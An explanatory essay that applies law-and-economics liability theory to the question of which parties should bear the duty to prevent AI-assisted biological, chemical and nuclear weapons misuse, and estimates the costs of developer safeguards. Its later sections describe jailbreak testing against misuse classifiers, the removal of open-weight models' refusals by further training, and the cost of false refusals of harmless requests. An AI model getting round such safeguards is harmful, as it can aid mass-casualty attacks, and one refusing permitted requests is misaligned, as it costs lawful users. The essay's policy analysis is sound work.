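# The cheapest-cost-avoider test applied to AI developers, material suppliers and users in weapons misuse

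## What the cheapest-cost-avoider test asks

The cheapest-cost-avoider test is a rule from the economics of accident law that places the duty to prevent a harm on the party that can prevent it at the lowest total cost, regardless of who would ordinarily be blamed. Some writers call this party the "least-cost avoider". Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, developed the idea in the 1960s, with car crashes as a leading example. The same reasoning applies to any harm that several parties could each have prevented, including the use of an AI model to help make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

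People disagree about where the controls on such misuse belong. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter urging Congress to make screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders mandatory (Quartz, 2026). Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed too, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an announcement by the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the letter. The materials-first position goes further, holding that governments should stop weapons misuse by controlling physical inputs and should not restrict AI models. Its critics reply that this frees AI firms from responsibility. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) came close to that complaint in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, which described the letter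 as a request for safeguards against a threat that the signatories' own technology had helped create. Two other signatories wanted more than the letter requested. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Letter to Prevent AI-Developed Biological Weapons*, the investor Geoff Ralston called on AI labs with biology models to screen their own users, and the microbiologist David Relman argued that AI companies must provide another point of control because DNA screening may sometimes fail.

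Four parties matter in this dispute. A model developer trains an AI model and decides who may use it and which requests it refuses. A DNA synthesis firm makes DNA or RNA to a customer's specification and can check the order and the customer before shipping, a process known as synthesis screening. A chemical distributor buys from manufacturers and resells to laboratories, factories and farms, so its staff see who buys what and how much. The end user asks the model questions and orders the materials. Nearly all end users have ordinary purposes, but a rare few are attackers.

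### Harm runs both ways

Economists call the harm from such misuse an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders and that those carrying out the activity do not pay. The usual example is factory smoke. Economists in the tradition of Arthur Pigou sought to act against the factory by making its owner liable, taxing the smoke, or keeping the factory out of residential districts.

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) argued that this way of putting the problem was wrong because harm is reciprocal. In one of his cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor next door. Silencing the machinery would help the doctor but hurt the confectioner, so a court that intervenes is choosing between more doctoring and more confectionery, and it cannot choose sensibly without knowing what each is worth. Coase was claiming that protecting either party imposes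 a cost on the other, not that both were equally at fault.

In a simple example, sparks from a railway's engines burn crops worth 100 on a nearby farm. The railway could fit a spark arrester for 30, or the farmer could move the crops away from the line, which would cost 20 in extra work and poorer soil. Either step would prevent the entire loss.

| Who acts | Cost of precaution | Crops lost | Total cost |
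|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The railway | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| The farmer | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Both | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The farmer is the cheapest cost avoider, although the railway makes the sparks. If the price of an arrester fell to 10, the railway would become the cheapest cost avoider, even though the fires would still start the same way.

If the two sides could bargain for free, the crops would move whatever the law was. Suppose the railway must pay for burnt crops. It faces a bill of 100, or 30 for the arrester, so it gains by offering the farmer 25 to plant elsewhere. Moving costs the farmer only 20, so the farmer gains by accepting. If the railway owes nothing, the farmer could buy it an arrester for 30, but moves instead because that costs only 20. Either way the crops move, and the law changes only who bears the cost. This is Coase's best-known result, but he regarded its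 premise of free bargaining as very unrealistic. Bargainers have to find each other, state their terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it, and these steps often cost more than the bargain is worth.

An AI developer and the future victims of an attack cannot complete the first of those steps, because nobody can name the victims in advance. They may number in the millions, across many countries, and a deal with some of them would leave the rest exposed to the same model. Coase thought regulation was most likely to improve on the market when a harm affects many people, as smoke does, but he warned that regulation is costly too and that doing nothing is sometimes better. Companies can find one another far more easily, and a few AI developers could in principle pay synthesis firms to screen. But a company that will never have to answer for an attack has little to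 gain from such a deal, so the lack of a bargain with victims also gives industries less reason to bargain with each other.

Where bargaining fails, liability tends to stay where the law first puts it, and making whoever caused the harm pay is not a safe default. Coase showed this with a hypothetical railway. Two trains a day provide services worth $250 a year, cost $100 to run and burn $120 of crops. If the railway must compensate the farmers, they no longer mind whether a crop burns or sells, so they plant more land beside the track and the damage doubles. Even a single train would then lose money, because it earns $150, costs $50 to run and burns $120 of crops, so the railway closes. Yet running both trains without liability would have raised total production by $20, even after subtracting the burnt crops and allowing for the land that farmers left unplanted. Coase conceded that other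 figures would favour liability. But whatever the figures, compensation changes the behaviour of the people who receive it. Similarly, if AI developers covered every loss from an attack, synthesis firms could have less reason to screen.

### Calabresi's three costs

Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) gave lawyers a way to make such assignments. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, says the book was new mainly in the question it opened with. Calabresi asked what society should do about accidents in general, whereas courts had asked whether A should compensate B for a particular injury. He treated the costs of accidents as what mattered.

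He divided those costs into three groups. Primary costs are the harm itself and what people spend to prevent it. Secondary costs arise from how losses are distributed, since a loss that would ruin one family does less damage when ten thousand policyholders share it. Tertiary costs are the expense of running the system, including courts, lawyers, inspectors and paperwork. A rule requiring inspectors to open every parcel of chemicals might lower primary costs but still be a bad one because of its tertiary costs.

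Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, objected that the second group mixes real costs with transfers. When an insurer pays a victim, money changes hands but society as a whole is no poorer; the real cost is the overhead of the insurance. This is right as accounting, but spreading losses still has value because people who dislike risk suffer from carrying it. The economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, therefore includes relief from risk in his description of an ideal outcome.

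The role of fairness is less clear. Calabresi wrote that he treated it as "a veto or constraint" on cost reduction (quoted in Geistfeld 2014). Coleman finds Calabresi's book unclear on whether fairness limits the pursuit of lower costs or is one more goal to weigh against them, and Posner complains that Calabresi never specified the constraint and rarely applied it. This matters for AI because the complaint that materials rules let AI firms avoid responsibility is largely about unfairness, and comparing costs cannot settle it alone. Coleman also points out that one could just as well build accident law around wrongs or violated rights, and he has come to think that the turn to costs did the subject more harm than good.

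### The formula

For the primary costs there is a standard formula, which Shavell sets out. Society's aim is to minimise

x + p(x)h

where x is what a party spends on precaution, including effort as well as money; p(x) is the probability of an accident when the party spends x; and h is the size of the harm if the accident happens. The product p(x)h is the expected harm. Shavell assumes that p falls as x rises, but by less and less, so that the first precautions do the most good. He writes x* for the level of spending at which the sum is lowest.

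Invented figures show how it works. Let h be 1,000.

| Spending, x | Probability, p(x) | Expected harm, p(x)h | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 5% | 50 | 60 |
| 20 | 3% | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 2.5% | 25 | 55 |

The best choice is to spend 20. Spending 30 would cost another 10 and remove only 5 of expected harm. The best choice still leaves an expected harm of 30, which economists call the residual harm. If h rises to 10,000 and the probabilities stay the same, the totals become 1,000, 510, 320 and 280, so spending 30 becomes the best choice. With weapons that could kill thousands, h is enormous while p is small and poorly known, so a modest change in someone's guess about p can greatly change the best amount to spend.

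Two rules of liability can lead a party to spend x* on precaution. Strict liability makes an injurer pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The injurer therefore pays for both precaution and harm, and has reason to minimise the same sum that society wants to minimise. Negligence makes an injurer pay only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. If the court has set the standard of care correctly, an injurer who spends x* owes nothing further, while one who spends less risks paying for the harm, so x* is again the cheapest choice. Courts need to measure only the harm to apply strict liability, but under negligence they must also work out x* and find out what the injurer did.

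### Who is best placed to decide

Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) start from the demand on courts in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of a *Yale Law Journal* article. They criticize the formula for negligence that the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947. As Pardolesi and Tassone summarize it in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, a defendant is negligent if B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss.

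Calabresi and Hirschoff showed how this can go wrong even when everyone has perfect foresight. Suppose an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5, and the victim could prevent it for $50. Under the traditional rule, a victim who was also negligent recovers nothing. Knowing this, the injurer expects the victim to take care and skips the $5 precaution. The accident never happens, but society has spent $45 too much on avoiding it. Dropping that rule creates the reverse problem, since a victim with the cheaper precaution could then leave prevention to the injurer.

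Under their alternative, the judge decides only which party was "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis" and to act on the result, not whether anyone should have prevented the accident. That party then bears the cost of the accident, which gives it a reason to do the analysis itself. Calabresi had earlier explained the idea in terms of a bribe. He imagined the loss falling on someone at random and asked whom that person would find it most worthwhile to pay to change their behaviour. In the railway example, a stranger who had to cover the burnt crops would pay the farmer 20 to move rather than pay the railway 30.

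The two lawyers added that a safeguard's cost should be divided among all the accidents it prevents. If a $100 device prevents ten accidents of the same size, avoiding each one costs $10. So if a safeguard helps an AI developer against fraud and hacking as well as weapons misuse, only part of its cost should count as a cost of preventing weapons misuse.

The Tribunal of Venice reasoned similarly in a January 2003 case that Pardolesi and Tassone describe. A schoolgirl was severely injured when she fell against the glass wall of a gym, and the school began using unbreakable glass only afterwards. The court found the public administration negligent. It added that this result was also efficient, because it placed the cost on the party best able to control the risk and invest in reducing it. The girl could have protected herself only by giving up the class. Potential victims of a biological attack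 can do hardly more to protect themselves, so the comparison is between companies further up the chain.

The idea of a single cheapest avoider assumes that either party, acting alone, can prevent the accident by taking a fixed amount of care, an assumption Shavell makes explicit. The railway example has this structure. So does Feldman and Frost's model for comparing liability rules in *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules*, where one party's precaution reduces the probability of an accident to zero. Safeguards against weapons misuse are less reliable than that, and they may overlap or reinforce each other.

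Calabresi and Hirschoff also saw that the party best placed to weigh the costs may not be the one best placed to act. An AI developer can test its model's uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. A synthesis firm cannot easily measure that, but it receives the order and can decline to ship it. Calabresi and Hirschoff offered no formula for such cases; the decision-maker has to compare one party's advantage in knowledge with the other's advantage in action.

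## Fixing the harm and the parties, and why the attacker drops out

The harm must be defined precisely before costs can be compared. "AI-assisted weapons misuse" is too loose, because the definition partly determines which parties appear able to prevent the harm. Suppose the harm is any deliberate biological attack that kills many people. The benefit of screening by a DNA synthesis firm then includes stopping attackers whether or not they use AI. If only attacks that depend on an AI model count, screening costs the same but has a smaller counted benefit, and the AI developer could, by definition, have prevented every case. The wider definition is better for setting policy, since victims suffer equally whether or not the attacker used a model.

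Who is best placed to prevent the harm also depends on the kind of attacker. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help from AI, but still be held back by their lack of skill and the physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment. Insiders can bypass the checks that stop outsiders. States already have strong capabilities and may gain less in relative terms, though even a small gain could matter when added to their specialist staff and advanced laboratories. A company that vets its customers can therefore do most against lone actors and small groups. The employer is better placed to stop an insider, and a state with its own laboratories may not need a commercial supplier.

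The list of parties also changes with the weapon. A biological attack would have to go through information gathering, design, buying, synthesis, testing and release. AI developers can intervene early, and synthesis firms can intervene at the step where a design becomes a physical molecule, which Chan and colleagues describe as a critical control point. The developer is often not a large AI company. They cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries.

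For chemical weapons, chemical manufacturers and distributors mostly replace DNA synthesis firms on the list of parties. Many of the relevant chemicals have large lawful markets, so a suspicious sale can look much like an ordinary one. The list also includes governments, because the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare certain chemical activities and admit inspectors.

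A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which ordinary distributors don't sell. Governments and licensed operators hold these materials, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian stocks in most countries. Whoever guards the material is the obvious candidate for the duty. An AI developer can still refuse to help, but refusal removes less risk when the attacker mainly lacks material rather than knowledge. The materials-first position is therefore most persuasive for nuclear weapons, but that is little evidence that it holds for biological weapons.

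### What the model adds

Once the harm is fixed, the analyst needs a baseline against which to measure a model's contribution. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for doing this for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. It defines marginal risk as the risk these models add beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search.

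Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the attacker's resources, describes the existing risk, lists the defences already in place, presents evidence of the risk the models add, considers how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. None of the six could show an added risk on its own, though Kapoor and colleagues did not conclude that they were wrong. In their own trial analyses, they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, where defenders can use the same tools, and considerable for faked sexual images, where the models let people without special skills target particular individuals.

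They pointed out that the accurate information a model gives about dangerous pathogens may already be on the internet. Newer evidence on the size of AI uplift has superseded the studies available to them, but anyone applying the test must still choose a baseline, and that choice can determine the result before any costs are compared.

Suppose three developers offer equally capable models. Expected harm is 100 if all three models have safeguards and 160 if at least one does not, because an attacker needs only one unguarded model. Safeguards cost each developer 10 and, for simplicity, work perfectly.

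| Decision | Baseline | Cost of safeguards | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer adds safeguards | The other two models stay unguarded | 10 | 0 |
| All three add safeguards | All three models are unguarded | 30 | 60 |

Both rows are correct. A developer may be right that its model adds nothing to what competitors already offer, even though the three developers' models together add 60. The first row suits a company deciding alone, and the second suits a legislator writing a rule for all three. If an equally capable open-weight model is already circulating, the second row also falls to zero, because nobody can recall the copies. The same arithmetic applies to a synthesis firm that defends a sale by saying the customer would have bought elsewhere.

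Existing defences raise the same difficulty. A model's refusal appears to add little if every synthesis firm already screens its orders, and much more if none does. An analyst who includes universal screening in the baseline assumes that the law requested in the June 2026 letter is already in force and working. The opposite mistake is to assume that every model refuses reliably, which makes screening look redundant.

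Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework offers no way to weigh a model's benefits against its added risk and cannot account for dangers nobody has yet thought of. The framework helps estimate the harm a precaution might remove, but deciding whether the precaution is worth its cost requires a separate calculation.

### Why the attacker cannot carry the duty

On a literal reading of the cheapest-cost-avoider test, the attacker is the cheapest cost avoider, because not attacking prevents the harm and costs nothing. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, describe the same puzzle for online platforms. A malicious user pays nothing to refrain from uploading a faked sex video, while the platform must pay for staff or software to find and remove it. In theory, the user is the least-cost avoider and should bear all the liability.

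Although the law already forbids mass murder, a legal duty prevents harm only if the person who owes it responds to the threat of legal sanctions. Spier and Van Loo give several reasons why wrongdoers may not. Victims may be unable to identify them, they may live beyond the reach of the courts, or they may have too little money to pay. In a 2020 case they cite, the American government moved to dismiss charges against Russian defendants who had "no exposure to meaningful punishment" even if convicted.

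The economics of the penniless defendant comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A judgment-proof person is one who cannot pay the damages a court would award. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because there is nothing more to lose. Instead of minimising x + p(x)h, the sum of precaution and expected harm, this person minimises

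x + p(x)y

where y stands for the person's assets and is smaller than the harm h. The earlier example, with a harm of 1,000, shows the effect. The last three columns give the injurer's own expected cost under strict liability, treating precaution as effort that leaves the assets untouched.

| Precaution, x | Probability, p(x) | Assets of 1,000 | Assets of 300 | Assets of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
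| 0 | 10% | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | 5% | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| 20 | 3% | 50 | 29 | 23 |
| 30 | 2.5% | 55 | 37.5 | 32.5 |

An injurer who can pay in full spends 20 on care, as before. One with assets of 300 spends 10, and one with assets of 100 spends nothing. Shavell proved that, in general, an injurer takes no care below some level of assets, and that above this level care rises with assets. Negligence works somewhat better. If the legal standard is 20, the injurer with 300 can meet it and owe nothing, so its total cost is 20, less than the 25 in the table. The injurer with 100 still spends nothing on care.

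Shavell was writing about accidents, where the injurer would prefer that no harm occurred. An attacker wants the harm, so he has no reason to reduce the expected harm, p(x)h, and only the prospect of punishment deters him. That prospect depends on both the chance of being caught and the severity of the penalty. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the injurer who cannot pay from the "disappearing defendant" whom nobody catches, two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. Prison may deter a person with no money, and better forensic work may deter one who expects to stay anonymous, but neither does much to deter a person who plans to die in the attack. Garoupa, Klick and Parisi (2005), in *A Law and Economics Perspective on Terrorism*, question whether the usual economic model of a rational criminal fits terrorists.

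Criminal penalties are still worth having because some people who consider an attack hope to survive it and have a lot to lose. But those who go ahead are disproportionately people whom the penalties failed to deter. This is why the comparison leaves out the attacker, who is still guilty of the crime. Lakdawalla and Talley (2005) similarly argue in *Optimal Liability for Terrorism* that when terrorists have killed themselves, fled or hidden beyond the reach of the courts, liability can influence an attack only indirectly, through other people who can take precautions.

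### When someone else should keep the gate

One remedy Shavell considered was extending liability to others who have assets and some control over the injurer. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) examined one form of this, the liability of third parties who can block misconduct by withholding cooperation. An accountant, for example, can decline to approve a client's false accounts. Kraakman set four conditions for making gatekeepers liable. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter the wrongdoer, and the gatekeeper must lack sufficient reason of its own to intervene. The gatekeeper must be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, and the law must be able to induce it to detect wrongdoers at a reasonable cost.

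Ordinary penalties fail against the attackers at issue here, whichever company supplies them. Private incentives to take care are also weak in all three industries. Spier and Van Loo consider the case for liability strongest when the victims are bystanders, as they would be in a biological attack, because a business has no commercial reason to protect people who are not its customers. Companies do have some reason to be careful, since none wants its name linked to a massacre. But a firm that screens pays for the checks and may lose impatient customers to one that does not, which may help explain why some synthesis companies asked Congress for a rule binding everyone.

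The three industries differ in how reliably they can prevent misuse. The developer of a closed model can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns and shut an account. An open-weight developer can act effectively only before release because, as Kapoor and colleagues note, it cannot afterwards withdraw the copies or, by default, see how people use them. A synthesis firm controls a physical product that nobody can download, although Chan and colleagues report that benchtop machines are making synthesis more widely accessible. A chemical distributor can also refuse a sale, but this achieves little if many other businesses sell the same product.

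In Lakdawalla and Talley's model, terrorists prefer weakly defended targets, so strengthening one building can divert an attack to another. The model concerns targets rather than suppliers, but an attacker looking for a seller could behave the same way. A duty on the whole industry therefore has a better chance of preventing a purchase than a duty on one company, which may only move the purchase to another seller.

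The cost of detection depends on what each company can see. An AI developer sees users' questions. Very many are innocent, and a student and an attacker may ask the same one. A synthesis firm sees more specific orders from named customers. A distributor's sales records may reveal little when a chemical has many ordinary uses. Under Kraakman's conditions, synthesis firms seem the most natural gatekeepers for biological weapons. Developers of closed models are also plausible, but open-weight developers are plausible only before they release a model. The case for distributors depends on the chemical. These conditions identify who could usefully bear a duty, but even the party that could do so most cheaply may face a high cost.

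### A precedent from cybersecurity

Paul Rosenzweig, a lawyer and former US Department of Homeland Security official, faced a similar choice of parties in computer security. In *Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider* (2013), he compared computer users, software makers and internet service providers, and never treated the hacker as a candidate. He argued that users cannot bargain over standard contracts, know less about the code than its writers, and have great difficulty organising themselves. He therefore thought software makers were probably the least-cost avoiders, with internet providers as further candidates because they can monitor traffic for malicious programs.

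Rosenzweig's evidence for choosing software makers was weaker than his reasoning about users. He cited an estimate that cybercrime and espionage cost the American economy $100 billion a year and suspected that fixing the code would cost less. Even if he was right, this doesn't show that software makers are the cheapest avoiders, because it leaves out how much of the $100 billion better code would save and what it would cost someone else to save the same amount. He conceded that slower innovation might reverse his conclusion.

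His version of the railway example also shows how much the result can depend on one input. Spark arresters cost $100,000 in his example, and he would make the railway liable if more than 100 farmers had land at risk. That threshold is right if each farmer would lose $1,000, the figure he used first, but it falls to 20 farmers if each would lose $5,000, the figure he used later.

Internet providers believed that the law restricted what they could do about malicious traffic, and Rosenzweig also thought it would be deeply unjust to give them "the liability without the authority" to act. Likewise, a synthesis firm or distributor that can be held liable for a sale needs a clear legal right to refuse it, and perhaps to warn competitors about the customer.

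### What lawful users can do

Rosenzweig's reasons for excusing computer users apply to most people who use AI models. Someone who asks a chatbot about homework or a recipe can do little for biosecurity beyond keeping the account secure. Laboratories, universities and companies can do more, because some of them hold hazardous materials and know the people who handle them. They can lock and count their stocks, record who uses them, vet staff before allowing unsupervised access, and order through institutional accounts that suppliers can verify. A company that builds a product on an AI model can also keep records of its users. Expecting any of them to work out a colleague's intentions or judge every AI conversation would be unreasonable.

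To illustrate the scale with invented figures, suppose a country has 10,000 laboratories, each with ten people who spend an hour a month on logs and stock counts, at $60 an hour. Each laboratory would spend $7,200 a year, and the country $72 million. If only one laboratory in twenty holds materials that justify the effort, limiting the duty to those cuts the total to $3.6 million. Vetting, locked storage, delayed research and the occasional exclusion of an innocent person would add to both totals. But locks and logs also prevent theft and accidents, so only part of the cost should be attributed to preventing weapons misuse. It therefore makes sense to ask for fairly strict care where the materials are dangerous and very little elsewhere. Conditions on federal research grants are one way to impose this.

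Making employers answer for their staff could support these precautions, but the form of liability matters. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998), a survey of the research, finds the case for employer liability strongest when employees could not pay for the harm themselves and the employer can supervise them. Strict liability can still discourage supervision, because records that help an employer catch a wrongdoer may also help a court hold the employer liable. It also suits non-profit bodies less well. One argument for strict liability is that a business facing the full cost of its accidents will reduce its activity level (how much of the risky activity it carries on) to what is worthwhile. Universities do not set the amount of research they do by profit, so the same pressure may not lead them to the right amount. A negligence rule avoids much of these problems, because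 a university that had locked its stores, kept its records and checked its staff would owe nothing if a determined employee deceived it anyway.

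## Estimating what prevention costs an AI developer

A developer can try to prevent weapons misuse before it trains a model, during training, while people use the model, or by not releasing it. The computing and staff time this takes appear in the company's accounts. Other people bear most of the losses from refused answers and delayed research, and nobody records those losses. The cheapest-cost-avoider test includes both kinds of cost.

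### Filtering the training data

The earliest precaution is to remove dangerous text before a model can learn from it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*, training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary text and others on filtered versions of it. A list of key terms cleared 91.58% of the documents in the main training set without further review, using almost no computing. A small language model could then read the rest and decide which to drop, which took an estimated 0.83% as much computing as training. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost less than $9,000 at an assumed $3 an hour.

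A leading developer would spend far more money on filtering, but perhaps a smaller share of its budget. The cost of filtering grows with the amount of text, whereas the cost of training grows with both the amount of text and the size of the model. With the same text and the same filter, a model ten times larger would reduce filtering's share to about 0.08%. But the developer might want a better, more expensive filter, and people still have to decide what counts as dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues needed 198,184 example documents to train their filter.

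The researchers saw no loss in abilities unrelated to the filtered material, but related abilities are the bigger worry. Their strictest filter removed every document that the word list caught, more than 8% of the total, because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns in a brief on biological safeguards that knowledge useful for developing vaccines can also help someone modify a pathogen. Filtering therefore also makes the model less useful to biologists with lawful questions. A developer that regrets the choice must pay for more training to restore the knowledge.

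The Chinese company Moonshot has measured a loss of this kind, though for hacking rather than weapons. Before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled. The previous model had solved only 33.3%, so the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement. The cuts lowered Moonshot's score by 9.5 points but lowered the best score among these open models by only 4.8, because another open model already scored 85.7%.

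The effect of filtering lasts, which matters a great deal for open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times as many as models with earlier safeguards. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information from outside sources, such as a search tool, so a developer that filters its data may have to pay for other precautions as well.

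### Training the model to refuse

In refusal training, staff write examples of good refusals and good answers, or rate a model's replies, and the developer trains the model on the results. Labour is probably the main cost. Only part of the spending goes toward preventing weapons misuse, because the same training teaches the model to be helpful and to refuse many other kinds of request. Any estimate of the weapons share would be largely guesswork.

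Refusal training alone gives limited protection against a determined person. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Anthropic's model Claude on a large set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. With only its refusal training, the model blocked 14% of them. The set included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the figure is weak evidence of how often Claude refused clumsy requests. Other people can also remove an open-weight model's refusals through further training.

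### Running misuse classifiers

A classifier here is an additional model that checks conversations and can stop an answer. Unlike filtering, it costs the developer money every time someone uses the main model. Users also lose an answer whenever it blocks a harmless exchange.

Anthropic's first prototype shows how large the second cost can be. Sharma and colleagues built it to be as hard to defeat as possible, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Their improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of the jailbreaks. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The increase in refusals amounted to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that it was not statistically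 significant.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these costs had limited the system's practical use. Their first redesign was harder to defeat but needed about 50% more computing than the original. They then added an initial check that reuses calculations the main model already performs and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that needs more computing. This cut the computing more than fortyfold from the first redesign. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final overhead at about 1%. In a month of real use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% less than the 2025 version. The comparison may understate the improvement, because a 2025 version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had refused about 1.74% of traffic.

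We can turn these percentages into money for an imaginary developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models and handles 10 billion exchanges. We assume each wrongly refused exchange costs the user $2 in lost time or value.

| Classifier | Extra computing | Harmless exchanges refused | Cost to users | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 version | $237 million | 38 million | $76 million | $313 million |
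| 2026 version | $10 million | 5 million | $10 million | $20 million |

The $2 value assumed for each refused exchange is the least certain number in this estimate. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, and some people who ask those questions are doing valuable work. If the average refused exchange were worth $50, the 2026 classifier would cost users $250 million a year, and the cost of computing would be small by comparison.

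Testing is cheap by comparison. Anthropic paid $95,000 in rewards in its first testing programme, where 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to defeat the prototype. It paid another $55,000 after a public trial of a later version.

### Blocking misuse and blocking use

A restriction on what people can do with AI may reduce legitimate use by more than it reduces misuse. Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023). They argue that restrictions are still warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can be targeted narrowly enough.

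The trade-off is severe for weapons because attackers are so rare. Suppose ten of the imaginary developer's 10 billion exchanges come from an attacker and the 2026 classifier stops nine of them. It also stops five million harmless exchanges, or more than 500,000 for every harmful one it stops. At $2 each, users give up about $1.1 million for each harmful answer blocked. Blocking an answer is well worth that much if it would have made the difference between a failed attack and a successful one, but not if the attacker could have found it in a textbook.

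Developers choose a point on this trade-off when they set how suspicious an exchange must look before the classifier intervenes. Sharma and colleagues first limited false refusals. On one set of ordinary conversations, for example, they let the false refusal rate rise by at most half a percentage point above the rate without the classifiers. They then picked the settings that blocked the most attacks within their limits. A company with impatient customers has good reason to work this way. Under Shavell's formula, a developer would instead start from the harm and work out how many refusals are worth tolerating to prevent it. The acceptable increase could then be far more than half a percentage point if the harm were catastrophic, or far less if it were minor.

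Better engineering can also improve the trade-off between resisting misuse and answering harmless questions. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers were harder to defeat than its 2025 ones and refused fewer harmless questions.

### Vetting users

A developer can also reduce false refusals by verifying users' identities. A virologist who has proved her identity and employer could get answers that the model withholds from unverified users. The Frontier Model Forum lists such identity checks among its experimental or proposed safeguards. It warns that they add friction, raise privacy concerns, may exclude people with lawful reasons to stay anonymous, and could be passed using a stolen identity. The developer pays for the checks, but users lose time and privacy.

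The cost of vetting users depends mostly on how many people need checking. If each check costs the developer $30 and takes an hour of the user's time, worth $60, vetting 200,000 scientists who want sensitive biology functions would cost $18 million. Vetting all 100 million users of a popular chatbot would cost $9 billion, nearly all of it spent on people who never ask about pathogens. Many of the scientists would also have to renew their checks when they changed jobs, and the developer would need staff to handle appeals from people it turned down.

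### Delaying or withholding a release

The bluntest precaution is to withhold a model. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim is to ensure safety and security measures keep up with development. AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) also links the slower releases to stopping bad actors from misusing the models.

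*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building and running models to safety and security work, and it was moving more than 100 others. At an assumed $500,000 each, 100 people cost $50 million a year. Anthropic would have paid their salaries anyway, so it gives up the work they would have done on new models rather than the $50 million. In announcing these steps, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but he gave no figure (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

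Lost revenue is a poor measure of what a delay costs society. If customers tire of waiting and switch to a competitor, the revenue the developer loses is only a transfer, like the insurance payments that Posner objected to counting. Society loses whatever people would have done with the better model in the meantime, including medical research. If customers switch to a less careful developer, some of the risk may also move with them.

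Investors did not seem to think the delay would cost Anthropic much. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. This is weak evidence, because it reflects one morning's trading in a company that had joined the stock market that month, and shareholders have no reason to count the losses of would-be users. Only part of the delay's cost can be attributed to preventing weapons misuse, because Anthropic also wanted the time to protect its models against theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how well they follow instructions and human values.

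### How much the models help an attacker

This spending is worthwhile only if a model without safeguards would make an attack more likely or more harmful. Researchers have tried to measure that uplift since 2023. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviews the early studies, and Chan and colleagues cover the later ones.

| Study | Participants | Compared with | Models | Result |
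|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT class exercise | 9 to 12 students without scientific training | Nothing | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bard, FreedomGPT | Potential uplift |
| RAND | 45 people of varied expertise | Internet alone | Not specified | No significant difference in the quality of plans |
| OpenAI | 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Internet alone | GPT-4 | At most a mild gain, not significant |
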